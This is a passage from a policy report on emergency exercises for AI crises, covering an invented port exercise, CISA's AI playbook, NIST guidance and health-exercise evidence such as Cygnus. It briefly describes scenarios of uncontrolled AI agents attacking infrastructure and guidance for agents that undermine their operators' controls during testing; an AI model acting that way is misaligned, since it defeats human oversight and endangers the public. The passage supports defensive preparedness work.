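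OpenAI told Curi that its preparedness exercises cover a range of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi gives no results from these exercises. Preparing for angry politicians is different from practising how to close an attacker's account or answer a foreign government at night. Companies may also practise such responses without disclosing it, and some have practised with officials in exercises the US government held with AI companies in 2024.

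A company could give governments useful evidence without revealing its exercise scenarios. For example, it could report how long its emergency line took to reach someone with authority to suspend a model, and whether that person could act outside office hours. Governments would then know whether the company's part of a coordination protocol was realistic before they relied on it.

### Did any exercise test an agreed protocol?

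None of the published accounts describes a test of a protocol for coordination between states in an AI emergency. The table covers the main exercises and the G7's plan. It leaves out cyber exercises in which AI only helped the attackers, though the World Internet Conference's study of 24 countries may have counted some of them.

| Organiser | Participants | Scenario | Agreed protocol between states tested? |
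|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Europe, UK AI Security Institute and Mila | 15 to 20 senior officials each in Germany, the Netherlands and France | Criminals misuse FlowGPT, then an open-weight rival appears | No; each group played one cabinet |
| RAND, Robot Insurgency | 50 officials and analysts in four runs | Uncontrolled AI agents attack infrastructure worldwide | No; participants advised the American president |
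| RAND, Societal Warfare | Former officials, law students, academics and researchers in seven runs | China exploits distrust of AI, then attacks AI infrastructure | No; players took the roles of American leaders |
| RAND, Viral Uplift | 119 officials, analysts and other experts in ten runs | An AI-generated virus causes a pandemic | No; the exercises concerned American preparedness |
| PECC and AI Safety Asia, Dalian | About 40 people from a dozen economies | Interacting AI systems disrupt shipping and trade | No; participants asked for a channel to be created |
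| Chatham House and AI Safety Asia, Geneva | No detailed public account | No detailed public account | No published evidence of a test |
| UN International Computing Centre, Geneva | Staff of UN bodies and other international organisations | An AI-driven crisis disrupts services and spreads misinformation | No sign of one; the focus was on decisions within organisations |
| G7 finance authorities | Finance ministries and central banks, possibly with private financial institutions | AI-driven cyberattacks on the financial system | No exercise reported yet; officials plan to test existing protocols |
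| OpenAI, internal exercises | Company teams | A range of undisclosed scenarios | No published evidence of a test |

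## How does a finding from an exercise become a change in a protocol?

Most of the AI exercises ended with a list of things participants wanted, such as clear thresholds or a channel to other governments. Emergency planners have a routine for turning this kind of list into new instructions and checking that the instructions work.

The American routine for acting on exercise findings is part of the federal Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP). According to FEMA, the after-action report and its improvement plan cover strengths, areas for improvement, how well each capability performed, and corrective actions. Under the definitions in FEMA's training course *IS-45 Continuous Improvement Overview*, a manager or tracking group then regularly asks the office responsible for each action about progress and missing resources.

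WHO's *Facilitators' manual for Debrief AAR* (2019) is more helpful on working out what went wrong. It deals with reviews of real emergencies, but its method suits exercises too. Reviewers first establish what people did and compare it with what the plans required. They then ask why the two differed before choosing improvements and deciding how to follow them up. The order matters because people who begin with recommendations can easily prescribe more training for a problem that training won't solve. WHO suggests about half a day for the discussion.

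### Four missing records

In the port exercise, which is entirely invented, the developer supplied only six of the ten records on an agreed list.

The evaluator's note describes only what happened. Five and a half hours into the exercise, the developer's government asked for the ten items, and six arrived within 20 minutes. The other four, including the accounts the agent had used and the number of copies still running, never arrived. The evaluator doesn't call the developer uncooperative, because that would be a theory about the cause.

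The evaluators ask the developer's lawyer why she withheld the four items. She explains that they contained customers' data, and that nothing in the protocol stopped the other governments from using them to fine the company. The officials who drafted the protocol had considered how fast records should be shared, but not what recipients could do with them. So neither a shorter deadline nor a letter reminding the developer of its duties would have helped. The missing records may also explain why one service reconnected too early, because the institute doing the safety check could not see how many copies were still running.

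The evaluators recommend limiting how recipients may use the records. Nobody has to act on this recommendation yet, so the organisers break it into corrective actions.

| Corrective action | Owner | Deadline after the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a new clause on sharing records | Legal adviser to the developer's government | 4 weeks |
| Prepare a version of the records without customers' names | The developer's head of security | 8 weeks |
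| Accept the draft or object in writing | One named official in each of the three states | 10 weeks |
| Train everyone who works night shifts at the contact points | The manager of each contact point | 16 weeks |
| Repeat the test | The exercise director | 26 weeks |

The old clause was short:

> The developer's government shall obtain the records listed in Annex B and share them with the other states as soon as possible.

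The new clause is longer because it has to answer the lawyer's objection:

> The developer's government shall request the records listed in Annex B within 30 minutes of the first notice. It shall pass them to the technical contact point of each affected state within 30 minutes of receiving them. Recipients may use the records only to contain the emergency and protect likely targets. If the developer withholds an item, its government shall tell the other states which item and why.

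Prosecutors in the port state object to the draft because they want to use the records in court. After some argument, the states add a sentence letting prosecutors request the same records through ordinary legal channels. This takes until the eleventh week, so the tracking group marks the action a week late and warns the people responsible for training.

In training, night-shift officers practise sending and opening sample records under the new clause, and the developer's lawyers practise approving them. Each contact point also deletes its copies of the old text so that an officer doesn't open the wrong version during a night shift.

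For the retest, the organisers hold a short functional exercise without warning. The scenario involves a failing payment network instead of ports, and different people are on duty, so nobody can just repeat what they did last time.

| Measure | First exercise | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Items the developer supplied | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Missing items for which it gave a reason | 0 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
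| Supplied items that the affected state's analysts could open | 6 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

The improvement from six to nine might have happened without the new clause, for instance because the company had come to trust the officials. The written reason for the one missing item is better evidence that the clause had an effect, since the old clause didn't ask for reasons. The retest also shows that the developer had encrypted two of the more sensitive files and nobody had sent the analysts the key, so the organisers have to go through the steps again for this new finding.

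If the tracking group had closed the case when the states accepted the clause, nobody would have discovered the unreadable files until a real emergency. The Tennessee Emergency Management Agency's *Corrective Action Program* makes a similar distinction. The agency tracks and reports the status of every corrective action, but it also wants a system for checking actions already carried out.

### CISA's two exercises

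The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has probably come closest to following this routine for AI. In June 2024 it held a four-hour tabletop exercise with 50 AI experts from 15 companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Cisco. The FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Defense also took part, and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed, according to CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*.

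CISA ran the exercise through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the unit that works with companies and foreign governments. Participants discussed what counts as an AI-related cyber incident, what information they would need to share, and how companies and the government could work together. Clayton Romans, the unit's associate director, told CyberScoop that one purpose was to establish a shared vocabulary with companies new to this work. CISA planned to use the exercise to help write a playbook for cooperating on AI security incidents.

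CISA then tested a draft in a second tabletop exercise. The participants included AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that were adding AI to their systems, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Testing a draft is useful because it is still easy to change. If a company can't work out whom to call, the agency can correct the page before anyone relies on it.

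Neither exercise tested a procedure that states had agreed on. The foreign agencies only observed the first, and the second tested an American draft that no other government had adopted.

CISA had planned to publish the AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook by the end of 2024. It appeared in January 2025 as the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. In its announcement, CISA credits about 150 AI specialists from government, industry and international partners who took part in the two exercises.

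The playbook explains how companies that develop, provide or use AI can voluntarily give CISA information about incidents and weaknesses in AI systems, and what CISA may do with it. It asks foreign partners of the JCDC, as well as American companies, to share this information. A foreign agency that learns of an attack on an AI system therefore has a suggested way to tell CISA, but no duty to do so. This makes the playbook much weaker than the coordination protocol in the hospital case, which binds four governments to a two-hour deadline.

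### What changed because of the exercises?

CISA planned from the start to put lessons from the exercises into the playbook, and its announcement credits the exercises with helping to refine the text. This is stronger evidence of influence than exists for most of the AI exercises. CISA has released exercise materials that include the scenarios, but it does not appear to have published the draft playbook or an after-action report, so outsiders can't see which sentences changed or why.

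CISA seems to have had the basic idea for the playbook's definition of an AI cybersecurity incident before exercise participants could tell it much. The definition covers anything that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of another system that the AI enables or creates, or of the information they hold. When Romans spoke to reporters about the first exercise, he already described threats both to an AI system itself and to a system that an AI had created. Participants may still have improved the wording.

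The definition usefully includes imminent danger, so nobody has to wait for harm before sharing a warning. It is less useful for the hospital attack, because nobody has compromised the agent itself. A hospital could still report an ordinary cyberattack, but the developer might reasonably conclude that the playbook does not apply to its customer's behaviour.

### The playbook since January 2025

When it published the playbook, CISA called it a "living document" and promised regular updates. CISA doesn't appear to have published a revised edition by early December 2026, almost two years later. There also seems to be no public account of a company using the playbook in a real incident. Companies may have used it without this becoming public, since much of what they would send to CISA is confidential.

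The unit responsible for the playbook lost most of its support staff six months after publication. A contract expired on 25 July 2025, and the number of contractors from one firm fell from over 100 to 10, according to people who spoke anonymously to Cybersecurity Dive. The contractors had written memos, arranged meetings and helped maintain relations with more than 100 federal agencies. Revising a playbook consists largely of such work. CISA said it was taking steps to avoid any effect on its operations. PYMNTS's *CISA Shifts Focus to Risk Management Amid AI Surge and Hiring Push* later reported an initial plan to hire 329 people across the agency.

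The legal protection for sharing has also been unreliable. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about cyber threats with each other and the federal government. It expired for six weeks in autumn 2025 and again briefly in early 2026, according to *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS. In September 2026 the House of Representatives approved a further extension, but only until 11 December (Alger, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, 2026). A company's lawyer who approved sharing one month could have good reason to refuse the next, even though the playbook had not changed.

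Even so, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has used the playbook's definition as a starting point for new guidance on AI incidents.

### The NIST workshop

On 14 May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incident management to find out where existing guidance fell short. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and other organisations took part. The workshop consisted of talks, a panel and group discussions, so it was not an exercise.

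The opening presentation, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), divided AI incidents into two groups. It used the playbook's definition for attacks on AI systems, including model theft, and proposed a second category for harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI. It put a state's use of AI accounts to run cyberattacks in the second category, where the hospital attack would also belong. Another presentation, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), pointed out that an AI system that helps an attacker write more convincing phishing messages also falls outside the playbook's definition.

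NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its main guidance on responding to cyber incidents. One part would deal with cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and a second might cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST also wants to set up a community of practitioners, which could use tabletop exercises to find gaps in the guidance. The plan gives no deadlines, so by the standards of an improvement plan, most of it is still a list of recommendations.

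In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instructions during training or testing and undermine their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes steps such as shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming that containment has worked before the agent resumes, and notifying the government, presumably that of the United States. If so, another country whose systems the agent had entered would still depend on the US government to pass on the warning.

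Some of the workshop's findings would affect the wording of an international protocol. Participants wanted contracts with AI suppliers to require notice of incidents and guarantee access to evidence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also discussed how keeping prompts and records of an agent's actions for investigators can conflict with protecting the sensitive information in them. The developer's lawyer faced much the same conflict in the invented exercise. Governments that change a clause on sharing records may therefore have to change their contracts with developers too.

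Even the shared vocabulary may need updating. A recent executive order directs American agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. Foreign officials can easily learn the new term, but a form or search tool set up only for "AI" might miss an American notice.

### Sharing among developers

At the workshop, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support, distinguished three activities. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines information sharing as a continuing exchange that helps everyone learn. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a qualifying incident, and incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it.

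A clause can fail when its readers disagree about its purpose. In the invented exercise, the governments wanted records to help them respond, but the developer's lawyer treated the request as if it were for a regulatory report. The new clause works better because it limits the use of the records to response. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns governments not to design voluntary sharing in a way that accidentally creates a duty to report.

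It also advises against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis. The advice suits its members, who would have to meet the deadlines, and following it too closely could delay an urgent warning. A provisional notice, like the one proposed for the port emergency, would avoid most of the conflict between warning quickly and analyzing thoroughly.

The forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as the first of its kind. The agreement covers weaknesses in advanced models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Progress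 Update*, the companies have shared all three kinds of information, and this has supported their safety and security work.

That is the forum's own assessment of its members, but the arrangement could plausibly spread some lessons quickly. If an exercise revealed that a common safeguard was easy to bypass, one company could warn the other five without waiting for a government to revise anything. The warning would not automatically reach governments or developers outside the forum, including all the Chinese ones. The forum plays no part in compulsory incident reporting. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes voluntary briefings to governments as a further possibility and calls for clearer legal protection to encourage responsible sharing.

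### Why this is harder between states

Within one country, a minister can usually order an agency to revise a procedure. Nobody has that power over three governments, and ENISA did not have it when Cyber Europe 2024 revealed the missing gas procedure. If a recommendation says "The participating states will improve their notification procedures", all three states are formally responsible, but probably none will take responsibility in practice. In the invented example, the organisers avoided this problem by asking one legal adviser to write the draft and one official in each state to respond to it.

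Every government also has to agree to the new text, and some changes may need a parliament's approval, so one reluctant state can delay a correction that all the others want. Negotiators may be tempted to get agreement by making the clause vaguer. If the port state's prosecutors had insisted on unlimited use of the records, a compromise such as "recipients shall use the records appropriately" would have satisfied the other parties, but it would not have given the lawyer who had to release the records a clear limit on their use.

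A government may want to keep secret that its contact point failed to answer, or that its power grid depends on a vulnerable model. But a duty officer who receives a new instruction without the reason for it may see it as pointless paperwork. The organisers could describe the weaknesses in a secret document and write a second, short one that gives each finding, its cause and the change in terms that all the contact points could read.

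Staff turnover affects both states and companies. The official who promised to revise a clause may move to another ministry before the deadline, and the successor may not know about the promise. CISA's loss of contractors shows that even an established unit can lose people suddenly. Each action should therefore be assigned to a post rather than a person and listed in the handover notes for that post. The tracking group can make the first call to the successor.

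### Keeping the text current

States can make revision much easier by putting the parts that change often outside the main agreement. The table shows one way to do this for an AI protocol.

| Part | What it contains | Who can change it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agreement | The duty to warn other states and the limits on using shared information | All the governments, with parliamentary approval where necessary | Years |
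| Annexes | Escalation thresholds, deadlines and the list of records | Senior officials from every state | Months |
| Manual | The notification form, backup channels and instructions for duty officers | A small secretariat, after consulting the contact points | Weeks |
| Contact list | Names of offices, telephone numbers and addresses | Each contact point, for its own entry | The same day |

The nuclear system already has a manual of this kind, which the IAEA can revise without reopening the two conventions. For the invented finding, the states would put the limits on using records in the main agreement, where a developer's lawyer could rely on them. They would put the 30-minute deadlines in an annex, since another exercise might show these are unrealistic.

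Some treaties go further and let changes to an annex take effect without every state's active consent, which lawyers call tacit acceptance. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea works this way for most of its technical rules. A change takes effect after a set period unless objections come from more than a third of the member states, or from states that together have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The participants in the Dalian exercise had shipping rules in mind as a precedent, and tacit acceptance is one of the features most worth copying.

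Aviation uses a similar method. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization can adopt a change to the technical annexes by a two-thirds vote, and the change takes effect unless a majority of member states disapprove. A country that cannot follow the new standard has to tell the organisation how its own practice differs. The same rule for AI emergencies would let a duty officer look up which neighbouring countries still need a minister's approval before they can send a notice.

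Under tacit acceptance, a government can become bound by a rule its own staff haven't noticed. An AI protocol could reduce this risk by requiring every contact point to confirm that it has received the new text and trained its officers. Some states may also opt out of a change, as a few did with the amended health regulations, so the contact list should show which version each state uses.

A fixed review date, such as 1 March every year, would help prevent the kind of neglect that seems to have affected CISA's playbook, because it would be clear when a review was overdue. A commitment to "regular updates" sets no such deadline. States could also require a review within a month of any real emergency. WHO's *After Action Review* also recommends reviews during an event, and states could do the same in long emergencies. Repeated attacks with an open-weight model might last for months, and an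 error such as a wrong telephone number would need correcting before they ended.

When an AI protocol comes up for review, the old text should stay in force until the states have agreed on a replacement and trained people to use it. Otherwise, a delay could leave them without a protocol, just as the protections in the American information-sharing law disappeared whenever Congress failed to renew it in time.

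States could also publish a list of corrective actions with the owner, deadline and status of each, while keeping sensitive details secret. An attacker would learn very little from an entry such as "Action 14, owner: port state, due in March, four months late", but journalists and legislators could use it to ask about the delay. Public pressure might have helped in Britain, where the government had not acted on all the lessons of its pandemic exercises before COVID-19.

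Owners who know the public is watching may rush to mark their actions as complete, or choose easy ones. The list should therefore show separately whether someone has changed the text, trained the staff and repeated the test. An independent evaluator, rather than the owner, should decide when to close an action.

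## Do exercises improve the response to a real emergency?

Completing the corrective actions from an exercise shows that people did what they promised, but not that they will respond better to a real emergency. An exercise can improve the response by revealing important faults, but only if someone fixes them and the fixes help during an emergency. Participants may also learn things that help them even if nobody changes a document.

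There is plenty of evidence that exercises reveal faults, much less that governments fix them, and very little on whether exercises improve outcomes in real emergencies. Nearly all of this evidence comes from health emergencies.

### What researchers have measured

Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017), in *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?*, reviewed 86 studies, 65 of them American. Straight after an exercise, participants generally knew more about procedures, understood their roles better and felt more confident. Organisations most often reported that they had found gaps in their plans. Only a few studies looked at long-term effects on people's work or at the response to a real emergency, so the reviewers could not tell whether the gains lasted.

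Newer reviews have not filled this gap. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, found 15 relevant studies, ten of which described a single exercise. Many relied on participant feedback, and only six reported enough detail to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. The team wanted to improve the design of exercises, not test whether they work, but it also called their effect on real emergencies "an underdeveloped area of research".

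*Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues, 2023) is more positive. It reviewed 29 articles and found exercises to be an excellent tool for improving disaster planning and response, according to Evidence Aid's *Simulation exercises for disaster preparedness* (2024). But those articles evaluated exercises, and a successful exercise doesn't show that the response to a real emergency will be good.

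A classic 2004 article by Perry found that exercises had rather limited results among professional emergency staff. Carlström, a health researcher at the University of Gothenburg, points out that people widely assume exercises work. That belief is older than most of the research on them.

A common way to judge training, the Kirkpatrick model, separates four levels of effect. For the duty officers in the invented port exercise, they would be:

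| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Were participants satisfied? | Officers say the exercise was useful |
| Learning | Do they know more? | They can state the two-hour deadline |
| Behaviour | Do they act differently? | In a real attack, they send the notice on time |
| Results | Does the response go better? | The ports reopen sooner and fewer hospitals lose service |

Most of the research measures only the first two levels, which a questionnaire can do on the day of the exercise. Measuring the other two usually requires a real emergency, or at least a later test that participants don't expect.

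### The same faults, year after year

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 74 exercises on biological threats that involved more than one department between 2009 and 2019. GAO's *Biodefense After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021) examined 19 after-action reports, 11 from exercises and eight from real outbreaks. It found 155 areas for improvement that affected several departments, and over two-thirds of these concerned coordination or information sharing.

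These problems recurred throughout the period and again during COVID-19. This suggests the exercises had exposed real faults, although the categories are so broad that problems in almost any large emergency would fit them. COVID-19 also revealed confusing public messages and neglected public health services, which had appeared less often in the reports. A four-day exercise probably shows little about what happens when official advice keeps changing for months.

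GAO could obtain detailed information on only 42 of the 74 exercises. In some cases the agency had not written an after-action report, and in others nobody could find one. Agencies also did not routinely compare results with one another to look for common causes, so an office could treat a recurring problem as a local mistake.

Officials used lessons from anthrax exercises and real outbreaks to revise the federal plan for biological incidents in 2017. Homeland security officials told the auditors that preparedness had improved steadily since 2009, but the federal and state partners the auditors interviewed still felt underprepared when COVID-19 arrived.

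### Cygnus: a warning and a board that stopped meeting

Exercise Cygnus tested Britain's readiness for an influenza pandemic over three days in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from government departments, the health service, local emergency partnerships and prisons. The scenario was set in the seventh week of a pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths.

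The exercise report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons. One concerned hospitals' plans to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would need a great deal of support to take them.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024), from the official public inquiry into the pandemic, traces what happened next.

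| Date | Follow-up to Cygnus |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | A ministerial committee discusses pandemic influenza but does not mention the exercise's main conclusion; it never meets again |
| March 2017 | The government creates a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board |
| August 2017 | A senior official warns that the programme lacks resources |
| Early 2018 | The board's original deadline for finishing the work passes |
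| April 2018 | Two ministers promise a further progress update in early 2019 |
| November 2018 to November 2019 | The board does not meet |
| 23 January 2020 | The board meets again, with COVID-19 already spreading abroad |
| June 2020 | 14 of the 22 lessons remain incomplete |

By January 2020 officials had drafted emergency legislation and made progress on managing excess deaths, but they had not finished planning for extra capacity in hospitals and social care. The board's work plan also left out three ideas from the ministerial meeting, including whether to keep people at home if their work was not essential.

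Several witnesses blamed Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic work. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry accepts this only in part, because the board would have missed its 2018 deadline anyway. Two former ministers argued that Yellowhammer helped, since the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff and could move them to the pandemic response.

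Other causes are less excusable. Officials changed jobs and took their knowledge with them, responsibilities overlapped, and jargon hid the fact that tasks were unfinished. Secrecy made matters worse. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another organisation took legal action in 2020.

Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise in February 2016, rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus. It produced 12 actions, including a briefing on South Korea's experience and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The Department of Health was supposed to assign the actions to people but never did, and it completed neither the briefing nor the comparison. In September 2020, it acknowledged that understanding the Asian response sooner might have helped it start building testing systems earlier.

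The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concludes that Britain would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on its exercises and had a better system for running them. This is plausible, but nobody can observe how Britain would then have fared. South Korea offers some support. After its 2015 MERS outbreak, it built up isolation beds and a network of laboratories, and in January 2020 it quickly found and isolated people who might be infectious. However, South Korea was learning from a real outbreak, which probably made these preparations much easier to fund, and it differs from Britain in many other ways.

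### Crimson Contagion: five months' notice

American officials had much less time. Crimson Contagion, a functional exercise led by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), ran from 13 to 16 August 2019. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals, and simulated a new influenza virus that had spread from China.

HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes problems similar to those that soon arose in the COVID-19 pandemic. HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. States did not know which channels to use to request information. HHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency ran separate information systems, which made it hard to keep a shared picture of events. The country could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines for itself, and HHS would need over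 $10 billion immediately to secure supplies.

HuffPost, citing the New York Times, reported that the Trump administration took little action on many of the lessons. HHS officials told the GAO that they could not address the findings because they were busy with COVID-19. The exercise's director signed the report's opening message on 9 December 2019, and the report is dated January 2020.

No government could have built a domestic mask industry in that time, but telling the states whom to contact would have taken only days. Uncertainty about who needed what information had also already come up in a 2010 anthrax exercise. Crimson Contagion is therefore weak evidence that governments ignore exercises, but it adds to the evidence that they keep rediscovering the same faults. Cygnus is a fairer test of whether a government fixes the faults found in an exercise, because Britain had more than three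 years to do it.

### Manchester: when rehearsal seems to have helped

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed hospital treatment. Two months earlier, local health staff had rehearsed for nearly the same kind of emergency.

Exercise Elsa, a tabletop exercise, introduced 108 health workers to a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. A week later, Exercise Socrates tested the plan in real time by simulating a bombing and gun attack at Manchester Airport with 187 casualties. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response to a mass casualty terrorist incident* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) later surveyed people who had responded to real attacks in the same year as the exercises, and interviewed 21 of the Manchester responders.

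The interviews give a plausible account of how the exercise affected the response. Officials were still refining the casualty plan when the bomb went off, but they used it because Socrates had given them confidence in it. Each hospital had already agreed how many patients it could take, so ambulance controllers did not have to phone around for beds. One clinician had learned in the exercise to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and did so. Staff had also fixed some small problems with blood supplies in the two months between the exercise and the bombing.

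The survey is harder to interpret. Of its 86 respondents, 79 had worked on the Manchester attack, and 36 had taken part in an exercise. Those 36 rated how well their training had prepared them at 3.61 on average, against 3.06 for the others. This was the only clear difference among 18 measures in the main comparison. The two groups rated their own performance about equally, at 4.06 and 3.94, and their organisations' command and coordination almost identically.

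The exercises may have raised confidence without improving performance, or they may have benefited everyone. Staff who had practised worked beside colleagues who had not, and some of those colleagues said they were glad of the help. The new plan, if it worked well, also helped both groups. Comparing people who took part in the same response cannot show which explanation is correct.

Skryabina and colleagues overstate their results when they call them "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. The ratings were subjective, people chose whether to answer, and the survey began almost three months after the attack. Several of the researchers worked for Public Health England, which had helped test the casualty plan. The study also provides little evidence about other services. Fire crews took more than two hours to reach the arena, a delay that the public inquiry into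 the bombing later criticised.

Even so, the account of the casualty plan is better evidence than a general statement that training was useful, because it identifies a decision, the reason for it and its benefit. Of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their ability to respond, while 5 of the 13 who had attended Elsa said the same of that exercise. The groups are small and overlap, but the difference fits the idea that people remember what they have done better than what they have discussed.

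Socrates used the Emergo Train System, a simulation method that costs much less than a live drill with hundreds of actors. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025) found in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System* that such methods can provide many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises. For AI emergencies, sending realistic messages to officials at their own desks may therefore be more useful than building an elaborate simulated data centre.

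### Do exercises mostly reassure?

The sociologist Lee Clarke argued in *Mission Improbable* (1999) that organisations often write plans for disasters they know too little about to control, such as a huge oil spill or a nuclear war. Clarke called these plans "fantasy documents", whose main effect is to convince the public, and sometimes the organisation itself, that the problem is under control. In 2009 the political scientist Thomas Birkland applied the idea to reports on lessons learned, which governments may produce to show that they have responded to a disaster, whether or not anyone has learned anything.

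Cygnus fits this argument well. Its report said plainly that Britain was not ready. But Matt Hancock told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that when he became health secretary in 2018 and heard about Cygnus and the board set up to deal with its findings, he "found that reassuring". The board stopped meeting within months. The inquiry concluded that exercise reports had become an end in themselves.

This danger may be greater for AI. Hospitals treat casualties every day, so they soon notice if part of a plan doesn't work. A government may go for years without an AI emergency, so a minister who believed that last year's exercise had solved the problem would see no evidence to the contrary.

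The main reply to doubts about exercises is that their most useful result may be that people meet, learn what the others do and find out whom they can trust. In Manchester, one participant said that many staff in a huge hospital never see each other and don't know what the others do. Another recognised people from the Socrates exercise on the night of the attack, and they got straight to work. A researcher who read only the after-action report and its list of repairs would have missed this.

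The relationships officials form in an exercise help, but the benefit fades. The Manchester staff had practised together two months before the emergency, and one wondered whether the training would have worked as well after six months. Officials in different countries see each other less often than colleagues in one hospital, and many change posts every few years. Knowing the right person also does not give that person the legal power to isolate a server. Good relationships could make the reassurance problem worse if officials leave an exercise feeling that they work well together and forget that nobody has written the missing procedure.

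The same exercise can produce both effects. Organizers could test how much of the benefit depended on the original participants by making an unannounced call a year later, when some of them have left.

### Rehearsing the wrong emergency

Influenza dominated British pandemic planning before 2020. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, no exercise in any of the four nations tested a pandemic caused by a newly emerging disease. So nobody practised mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Cygnus started in the seventh week of its simulated pandemic, so participants could not practise stopping the virus early.

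Participants in Alice did discuss quarantine and contact tracing, but for only 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. No one in the health department or its public health agency considered the two exercises together and asked how Britain would slow a new disease on the scale of the Cygnus outbreak. Neither scenario matched the outbreak that later occurred, because participants had rehearsed stopping only a small outbreak and had treated the large one as unstoppable.

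An exercise can still be useful when its scenario turns out to be wrong. Crimson Contagion concerned influenza, but its findings on leadership, money and masks also applied to COVID-19. Socrates simulated an airport attack that included gunmen. The real arena attack did not involve gunmen, but hospitals faced similar injuries in similar numbers. Which lessons transfer seems to depend more on the tasks people have to perform than on the details of the scenario.

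Exercises can miss very specific tasks. HHS had never rehearsed bringing Americans home during a pandemic, even in Crimson Contagion. When the first flight from Wuhan reached its quarantine site, the department's agencies were unsure who was in charge.

Adding more kinds of scenario doesn't automatically solve this. Of the 71 American exercises whose subject the GAO could identify, only 22 concerned natural influenza, while 24 involved deliberate attacks, 13 other natural human diseases and 12 animals or plants. Organisers of AI exercises could vary their scenarios and keep a list of tasks that no exercise has yet included. A series of exercises with ten different attackers would still leave a large gap if the developer could simply close an account in every one.

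The UK Covid-19 Inquiry suggests letting outside experts challenge the plan for each exercise. An outsider reviewing an AI exercise might ask what happens if the model's weights are already public, or if the emergency lasts six months. There is good reason to include such questions, since officials may avoid them because they don't have an answer.

### Pegasus: what has Britain changed?

Britain held its next big test, Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025. It was a "Tier 1" exercise, which NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* defines as a national exercise that involves ministers and activates the government's crisis committee. Thousands of people from all four nations took part.

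The design corrected several weaknesses of Cygnus. The invented disease was an enterovirus from a fictional island, not influenza. According to a ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025), participants spent 18 September on the disease's emergence, 9 October on its containment and 30 October on its mitigation. They therefore had to consider how to stop the outbreak as well as cope with it. The government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026.

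The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March 2026, draws on early findings from Pegasus and replaces the 2011 influenza strategy. Updating the 2011 strategy was one of the tasks left unfinished after Cygnus. The main measures, according to the UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, are plans to build services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, enlarge stockpiles of testing supplies and draft a law that covers many kinds of pathogen.

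These measures came only partly from Pegasus. The strategy also uses lessons from COVID-19, which had already shown that Britain lacked mass testing, and fulfils a promise the government made in response to the inquiry. Without the exercise's detailed findings, nobody outside government can tell which measures Pegasus changed. Many of the measures are also still promises, as the Cygnus work plan was.

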